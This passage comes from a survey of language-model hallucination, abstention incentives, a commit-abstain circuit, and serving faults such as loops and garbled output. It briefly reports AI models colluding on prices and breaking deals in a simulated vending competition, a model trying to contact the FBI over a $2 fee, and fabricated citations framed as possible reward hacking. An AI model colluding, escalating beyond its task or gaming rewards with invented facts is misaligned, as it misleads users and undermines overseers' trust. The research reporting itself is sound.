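Most of these tests use short answers. An AA-Omniscience answer is often a name or a number, and Chroma's two tests have long inputs but short outputs. Even the overviews in *KGHaluBench* are only about 200 words long. The results show what a model does when asked directly for a fact it doesn't know, but not how often it guesses at such facts in a long text, where it could leave them out.

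The writer of a long text chooses most of the facts in it, so a model can leave out an architect's name that it doesn't know, and nobody will notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent therefore doesn't directly measure the share of false claims in its essays, which could be very low. Gemini 4 Argon, with its rate of 4 percent, doesn't necessarily write more accurate essays.

A model may also fail to abstain when writing a long text, because nothing marks where it should consider abstaining, as a question does. Jung and Gonen found that models were much more likely to invent details when a question took a concept's existence for granted. A model's own text can also take something's existence for granted. Once the history of the Marrick Head lighthouse has named Thomas Arkley as its first keeper, the model has to write something about him next, and whether he existed no longer comes up. No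 one has tested whether the effect found with questions also occurs in a model's own writing.

Abstention in a longer reply can also be incomplete. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their judge had counted as abstentions. In 23 of them, the model then made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of the 64 contained something false. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen3 8B replied that there was no well-known event of that name, then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a plane in 2017.

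Scoring can make abstaining look worse than it is. Robertson and colleagues count a requested fact as wrong if the model states it incorrectly or leaves it out, so a model that omits an uncertain birthplace gets the same mark as one that invents a town. They found that about 40 percent of replies from the more capable models contained one hallucinated fact, but many of these may be omissions. A test for long outputs would have to count invented details, silent omissions and openly stated gaps separately.

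### What each error costs

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Llama 3.1 8B described as many subjects correctly as Gemma 2 9B and far fewer incorrectly, so it is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does any harm.

Choosing between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 is harder. Out of 100 questions, Sonnet 4 gave about four fewer wrong descriptions than GPT-4.1, but also about 45 fewer correct ones. Sonnet 4 is the better choice only if a wrong description does more than ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. That could be true for a lawyer checking a precedent, but it is unlikely for someone who wants to know about a painter. GPT-4.1 may also have broader knowledge, in which case abstaining doesn't account for the whole gap in correct descriptions.

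An abstention can also mislead. Sonnet 4 replied that the dates of the gardening workshop and the planting were not in the chat history, which was false and would have discouraged the user from looking. It could have replied that it had not found them. An abstention does less harm when it is limited to what the model found or knows and leaves open whether the answer exists.

Test designers also have to decide how much these errors count. *KGHaluBench* gives one point for an abstention and up to three for a reply, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it would get more than one of the three facts right on average. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5 percent. Guessing can still lower a model's index score. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly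 and abstains on the rest. If it guessed on the other 50 and got 10 right, its accuracy would rise by 10 points, which would add one point to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from zero to 100 percent, which would subtract five.

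## Why a model guesses: training incentives and internal measurements

Most tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this is why hallucination persists. They say pretraining produces a model that makes up facts, and later training doesn't fully correct this because developers choose between versions of a model largely by accuracy.

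### What a guess is worth

Under accuracy scoring, a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave each model the questions alone, then repeated the test with a note that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

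| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones, so most of its abstentions had been justified.

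Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model rate replies from 1 to 10. The benchmark's instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

When wrong answers are penalized, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only above a certain level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues choose that threshold, *t*, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with an 80 percent chance of being right then averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 70 percent chance averages −0.2. The table gives the average score for guesses at four levels of confidence.

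| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the argument, misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.

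### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but test designers have usually done it without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

They tried this with four models and a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows each model's average score without and with this check.

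| Model | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, 1-point penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When models were given only the question, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was also stated, the check raised every score. Part of this reversal came from the experiment's design, because when models were told to guess, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

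The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well under an open rubric may still have to estimate how much an error would matter in ordinary use.

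### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true statements will generally still write some false ones, even if many of the training statements are admissions of ignorance. Their proof relates writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the same source as the training data and half of them random plausible falsehoods. A program sorts the pile using the model. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. When the model writes freely, its error rate is at least

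2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration, here the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and in the source. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

Each kind of sorting mistake leads to errors in writing:

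- **The program accepts a falsehood.** The model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/*E*, so it will sometimes write it.
- **The program rejects a truth.** In a calibrated model, rejected statements as a group still make up the right share of the output. Since falsehoods far outnumber truths, most of that share is false.

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the program sorts birthdays missing from the data no better than a coin toss would. It gets half of them wrong, and doubling that gives an error rate close to 100 percent for such facts.

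A second theorem covers facts with no pattern. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. The hallucination rate is then, with at least 99 percent probability, no lower than

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If 20 percent of 100 million birthday examples are one-off facts, each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and δ is zero, the bound is about 18 percent. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. In the same way, the share of one-off facts indicates how many facts the data has missed. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link.

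Some errors have causes other than rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D. Models also often invent references to books and articles. Real references usually occur in many places, so the theorem gives no reason to expect many errors in them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

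*Innovation* (2026) describes a limit of the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala on which this work builds. In that theory, a fact is anything that the source of the training data can contain, so if a model trained on Wikipedia produces a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia, it counts as a hallucination. The newer theorems instead assume that statements are already divided into valid ones and errors.

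Kalai and colleagues argue that these results don't make hallucination inevitable, because the results apply only to base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that answered questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web summary of the research, better accuracy won't remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

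### Changing the reward during training

The open-rubric experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but not the training, so it cannot show that accuracy scores made these models guess. Reinforcement learning experiments provide more direct evidence. *KARL* (2026) reports that when a model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, it quickly stopped abstaining while its accuracy kept rising, as the incentive argument predicts.

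Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain too often. Early in training, it may get so few answers right that abstaining nearly always earns more, and it can stop answering before it learns to tell when its answers are right. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining led to far fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

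A model trained with a fixed reward learns one level of caution. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target *t* the prompt stated, using the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). In an earlier failed attempt, the model abstained equally often at every target. They traced the failure to a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation.

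Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and abstains twice. The table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

| | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, with division | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer, with division | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Abstention, without division | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| Wrong answer, without division | −0.25 | −2.25 |

The division removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one, so training gives the model little information about the target. He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. Across eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on about 19 percent of questions at a target of 10 percent and 49 percent at a target of 90 percent. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model therefore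 became more cautious when given a higher target, as instructed, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90 percent target.

The evidence from released models is less clear. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

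Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, so they may supply citations simply because the user asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that reward may have caused the fabrication, but that proving this would require changing the reward during training.

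### Whether a model has a signal to act on

Better incentives can help only if the model has an internal signal that separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that it has no such signal. According to the paper, a transformer only continues patterns of words, a low probability reflects unusual wording rather than a lack of knowledge, and "I don't know" is just another pattern. The paper's evidence is an external program that checks answers against a database and blocks the false ones. The program's success shows that external checking works, but the model could still have a useful signal of its own.

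Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such a signal. They gave models SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, with four options, and measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. The effect was roughly ten times that of other factors, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant information.

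To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, they changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B as it answered. They averaged its states over 25 confident answers and 25 unconfident ones, all of them correct, and used the difference between the averages to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

This is good evidence that models have a signal to act on, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence in the chosen option minus confidence in abstaining, so the change they applied could include a direct preference for or against abstaining. Models also don't automatically use the signal. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 percent of the questions, too few to analyse.

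### The commit-abstain margin

If a model has a signal, it should be possible to see why it sometimes answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three test sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions:

- **KUQ** includes questions with no known answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
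- **SQuAD 2.0** includes questions that the accompanying passage seems to answer but doesn't.
- **MuSiQue** requires facts from several documents, one of which may be missing.

For each question, they took the model's scores for the first token of its reply. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score among the answering tokens minus the highest among the abstaining ones. One unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25, so at temperature 1 the top answering token was about 26 times (*e*^3.25) as probable as the top abstaining token.

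The list also contains "I" and "Sorry", which can begin a refusal, but these test questions gave the model little reason to refuse. Lim and colleagues found that abstention and refusal have distinct but not independent internal representations.

In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure ranged from 64 to 91 percent across the 30 combinations of model and test set. Even so, the margin favoured answering for an average of 27 percent of unanswerable questions. The models therefore had information about which questions were unanswerable, but it often did not affect the first token enough to favour declining.

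### An early build-up and a late correction

Each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of several attention units, called heads, and of a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The margin is approximately the sum of all these components' contributions, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the ones that affected it most.

1. They attached an adjustable gate to each component, which could let its output through or block it.
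2. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. They repeated the training with pressure to open every gate, and again with pressure to close every gate.
4. They labelled components whose gates stayed open under closing pressure as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed under opening pressure as promoting abstention.

These components, the commit-abstain circuit, made up 2.0 to 11.8 percent of each model, with a median of 5.2 percent. The answering components tended to come earlier in the network. When a model correctly abstained, the answering token's lead grew through about the first 80 percent of the layers and then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the lead grew through about the first 90 percent, and the drop after that was too small to reverse it.

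The labels depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether its contribution is positive. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested the labels by ablation, removing components and observing what changed.

| Components removed | Abstention became an answer | Answer became an abstention | Change in separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
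| Abstaining | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Answering | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the abstaining components mostly turned abstentions into answers, as expected. But removing the answering components did so even more often, which would not be expected if one group simply promoted answers and the other suppressed them. The answering components evidently also carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question. Removing the same number of random components lowered the separation score (the 81 percent figure above, written as 0.81) by only 0.069.

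Strengthening the components had effects closer to what their labels predict. Moderately strengthening the answering components raised wrongly answered questions from 29.6 to 41.8 percent and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0 to 21.0 percent. The same increase in the abstaining components reduced wrongly answered questions to 19.7 percent and raised needless abstentions to 41.5 percent. A tenfold increase in the answering components almost eliminated needless abstentions, but even with a thousandfold increase in the abstaining components, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. This supports the idea that the late correction is too weak.

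### Using the circuit to decide

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components as input. It was right on 81.4 percent of questions, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin alone. A similar network given the same number of randomly chosen components scored about 69 percent, almost the same as the margin, so the gain came from the circuit. The best existing detector they tested, which was also trained on the models' internal states, averaged about 79 percent.

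Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. If the tests had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the baseline figures imply, wrongly answered questions fell only from about 30 to 25 percent. The unmodified models' needless abstentions slightly outnumbered their wrong answers, so their main problem on these tests was telling answerable from unanswerable questions, rather than a general preference for answering.

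The study covers only questions that nobody can answer or whose answers are missing from the supplied text. It does not cover cases where a model doesn't know a recorded fact, such as the name of a real lighthouse's architect. Those cases are central to Kalai and colleagues' argument, and the same components may not control how a model responds to them.

### After the first token

The margin, measured before the model writes anything, matched the model's eventual choice in 97.6 percent of replies of up to 256 tokens. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then changed course. The margin therefore predicts whether the model will abstain in a short reply, but it does not show how the choice changes during a long output.

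In a long output, the choice of whether to guess comes up again with every detail, and earlier text can affect it. Using semantic entropy, Chakrabarti measured less uncertainty about a false claim that followed another false claim than about the first in a run. A model's uncertainty could be high when it first names Thomas Arkley as the keeper at Marrick Head and much lower when it describes his drowning.

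Measuring the margin again at every token would not be enough to track this. After "The tower's architect was", a continuation rarely begins with "Unfortunately". The model's chance to abstain came a few words earlier, when it could have written about the lamp instead. A margin for long text would have to compare tokens that commit the model to a specific detail with tokens that lead to a vaguer statement or another subject.

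## Reports from systems in use

Users of a public service see only the model's output and cannot measure its internal state. A fault in that output may come from the model or from the serving system, which is the hardware and software that run the model.

### Loops in document transcription

The best counts of loops in practical work come from document transcription, where a job has thousands of separate pages and a program can check every output. Van Strien reports results from a leaderboard that compared 26 models in November 2026 on 2,165 pages from scanned biology books. Nineteen of the models looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6 percent, or at least 130 pages. Among the runs whose tokens he could recount, 749 of about 41,000 outputs were loops, or 1.8 percent.

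Four models invented the same sentence about a quick brown fox when given a blank page. Three wrote it once and stopped, but OvisOCR2 wrote it 1,490 times and failed to end its output. OvisOCR2 looped on 55 pages altogether, or 2.5 percent.

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested transcription models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including legal documents and handwriting. They counted an output as a loop if it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and contained repeated passages. They also trained five models further, first on correct transcriptions and then on pairs of outputs, to teach them to prefer the better one. Where possible, they used a looping output as the worse one, much as Liquid AI did with its reasoning model. The table shows the share of pages whose transcriptions looped.

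| Model | As released | After training on transcriptions | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

Many of these percentages represent only a few pages, since one page is 0.20 percent. The paper gives olmOCR's final rate as 0.40 percent in one place and 0.60 percent in another, a difference of one page. Still, preference training reduced loops in all five models. Training on transcriptions did not always reduce them. The smaller Qwen model looped on 3 pages before this training and 16 after, although its transcriptions became much more accurate.

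Five other open models looped on 5.65 to 21.98 percent of the pages. One of them, Dots OCR, looped on 6.9 percent, while van Strien's figures work out to 3.9 percent for what appears to be the same model on biology books. A rate from one collection is therefore not a reliable estimate for another. Cardoso and colleagues give no loop rates for commercial models. They work for Dharma-AI, which released the trained versions of olmOCR and Nanonets as its own models.

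Loops also take up computing time. Cardoso and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three collections of pages, with up to 30 requests at once. They estimated how long each job would have taken if every looping request had lasted only as long as the average request that didn't loop.

| Collection | Actual time | Estimate without loops | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 10% |
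| 2 | 11.2 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 4% |
| 3 | 7.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 42% |

In the third collection, all the normal requests finished almost three minutes before the end, and the machine spent the remaining time on requests that were looping. A busy service would have started new pages during those minutes, so 42 percent is probably an overestimate for continuous use.

Normal requests also took 15 to 71 percent longer on average while another request was looping. A growing output takes up more memory, which leaves room for fewer other requests. But the pages processed during a loop may have been harder than the rest, and the researchers did not rerun them without the loop.

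### ChatGPT's nonsense replies in 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical answers. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why* (2024) quotes one reply that contained the words "glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth", mentioned the jazz pianist Bill Evans and then repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the replies to an optimization that the company had introduced that day. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results. Some Reddit users had wrongly suspected a change in the temperature setting, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. Their guess was reasonable because a high temperature produces similar text.

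A program handles each token as a number, and OpenAI said the system chose slightly wrong numbers. Numbers that are close together can stand for unrelated tokens, so a small numerical error can produce a meaningless sentence. OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after first announcing an investigation and reported normal service about seven and a half hours after that announcement.

### How a serving fault corrupts the choice of token

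Anthropic had more trouble finding the cause of a similar problem in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, describes three overlapping faults in its serving systems. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected the choice of tokens.

The first of these was a configuration error introduced on August 25 to servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The same models on other companies' platforms did not have the problem, which is good evidence that the models themselves were sound.

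The other fault could remove the best token from consideration:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. It is too large for one chip, so these probabilities are on many chips.
2. The system applies top-p, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. To do so, it has to find the most probable tokens across all the chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate search for this.
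3. The search sometimes returns the wrong candidates and leaves out the most probable token.
4. The system samples from the remaining candidates.
5. The chosen token goes into the context, and the model continues from it.

The harm depends on how much probability the model gave the lost token. In the "So long and thanks for" example, losing "all" would raise the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.59, and the sentence would still make sense. But if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99 percent after "The capital of France is" and the system wrongly loses that token, it has to choose among tokens that shared the remaining 1 percent, even though the model's probabilities were correct.

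In December 2024, Anthropic had already seen the most probable token disappear at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, had converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that needed to identify the same token as most probable therefore rounded differently and could identify different ones. Engineers added a workaround.

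On August 26, 2025, Anthropic released code that fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a separate error in the approximate search. The error occurred only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

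Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This supports the objection that the simple compounding formula ignores recovery. It also means a test that scores only final answers can miss a fault that adds wrong tokens earlier in the output.

The decoding rule can cause similar problems even when the hardware works correctly. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, about its coding agent Codex, describes a bug in constrained sampling, which excludes tokens that would break a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. According to OpenAI, under 0.25 percent of sessions were affected.

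### Cases from 2026

On August 19, 2026, users of Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began reporting strings of unrelated words. When one user asked for a PDF, the answer began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026). The technology site TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem. Starting a new session often helped, but some users still got nonsense after several attempts.

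No one outside xAI has established the cause. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) cites a company statement that called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch". But the statement came from the Grok account on X, and Gizmodo notes that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's report, says xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Grok's answers resemble ChatGPT's in 2024, which would fit a serving fault, but a wrong temperature setting could also produce them.

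The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported that its GLM-5 models produced garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, links these failures to heavy load on the serving system. If the same request succeeds under light load but fails under heavy load, the model's weights alone cannot explain the failure.

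Repetition can also come from the application around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the program to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, but instead repeated it at every later turn. The session still contained a record of Claude's actions but not the reasoning behind them, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive.

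Sinha and colleagues had suggested that removing earlier reasoning might keep a model from continuing its own mistakes. That may work for a running total, where each turn is simple, but a programming job depends on the model's earlier reasoning, and losing it makes the model repeat work. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company confirmed that the serving system was unaffected.

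Training can also make a model use words that don't belong, and this kind of fault stays with the model wherever it runs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why some of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Training had rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained these words. The model then used them more often, and OpenAI included some of its answers in later training data, which made the words more common still. The company found that its models also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

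### Unreadable reasoning traces

Developers and outside observers have also noticed passages in reasoning traces that people cannot follow. In OpenAI's o3, for example, opaque wording alternated with simple repetition. Some observers think the repetition does nothing and is left over from training that put too little pressure on the model to write clearly. Others suspect that some of the opaque wording helps the model reason. Other leading models perform well with readable traces, so unreadable text does not seem necessary for good reasoning.

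A trace can look meaningless and still affect the answer. One could test this by deleting the repeated stretch, letting the model continue, and comparing its accuracy with that of the original. jiguack ran a similar test by closing overlong traces. This recovered an answer in eight cases, and in those the model did not need to continue the trace.

### Breakdowns in long agent runs

An agent that works for days has more time to become confused than a chatbot that answers one question. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In his May 2026 talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson said a run in the current version lasts 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other tests he listed.

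In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the human it was compared with, but every model's results varied widely. *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*, from systems-analysis.ru, describes runs in which the model misjudged the state of the business and then went off on tangents or fell into destructive cycles. In one case, Claude treated a $2 daily fee as a cybercrime and tried to contact the FBI. As in the Marrick Head example, the model continued from a mistaken belief that had become part of its context.

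Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the current version covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens, and that its main score is an average of five runs. That much text does not fit in a context window of one million tokens, so the system has to drop or condense older material. Confusion late in a run could therefore come from lost information, as in Claude Code, as well as from the model.

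In August 2026 results from a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models coordinated prices by email and that GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Competitors take each other's customers, so this balance can't be compared with that of a model running alone.

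An average balance also gives little information about breakdowns. Four runs that end with $10,000 and one that collapses to zero have the same average as five steady runs of $8,000. Five runs are too few to measure a rare failure. A model that breaks down in 10 percent of runs has a 59 percent chance of completing five without a breakdown.

### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

People post strange answers but rarely ordinary ones, so the number of complaints depends heavily on how many people use a service. Zhipu's systems handle hundreds of millions of coding requests a day. At that volume, a failure that affects one request in a million would happen hundreds of times a day.

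A common fault can also be hard to recognise from complaints. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some people got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation. Only the company's logs could show how many requests had gone to the wrong servers, and these figures don't measure how many answers were noticeably worse.

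The text alone seldom identifies the cause. A high temperature or faulty arithmetic can produce strings of unrelated words, and a long run of one repeated word can lead to unrelated text even when the serving system works properly. Chroma's copying tests also produced random text, but Chroma reached most of the models through their makers' services and could not inspect the hardware. The following signs help to narrow down the cause:

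- If the same model works on another company's platform with the same prompt and settings, suspect the serving system.
- If the failures began suddenly without a new model, look for a recent change to the serving system, the settings or the application.
- If the same request fails only under heavy load, or fails intermittently at temperature 0, the serving system is the most likely cause.
- If lowering the temperature or removing a repetition penalty stops the failure, the decoding settings at least contributed to it.
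- If the failure appears in one application but not when a developer sends the model the same full context directly, suspect the application.
- If the same odd words or loops appear on several platforms with ordinary settings, the model's training is the more likely cause.

The most useful test for the Grok incident would be to run the same model with the same prompt and settings on two different servers. Users could not do this because they could not choose the server or the settings.
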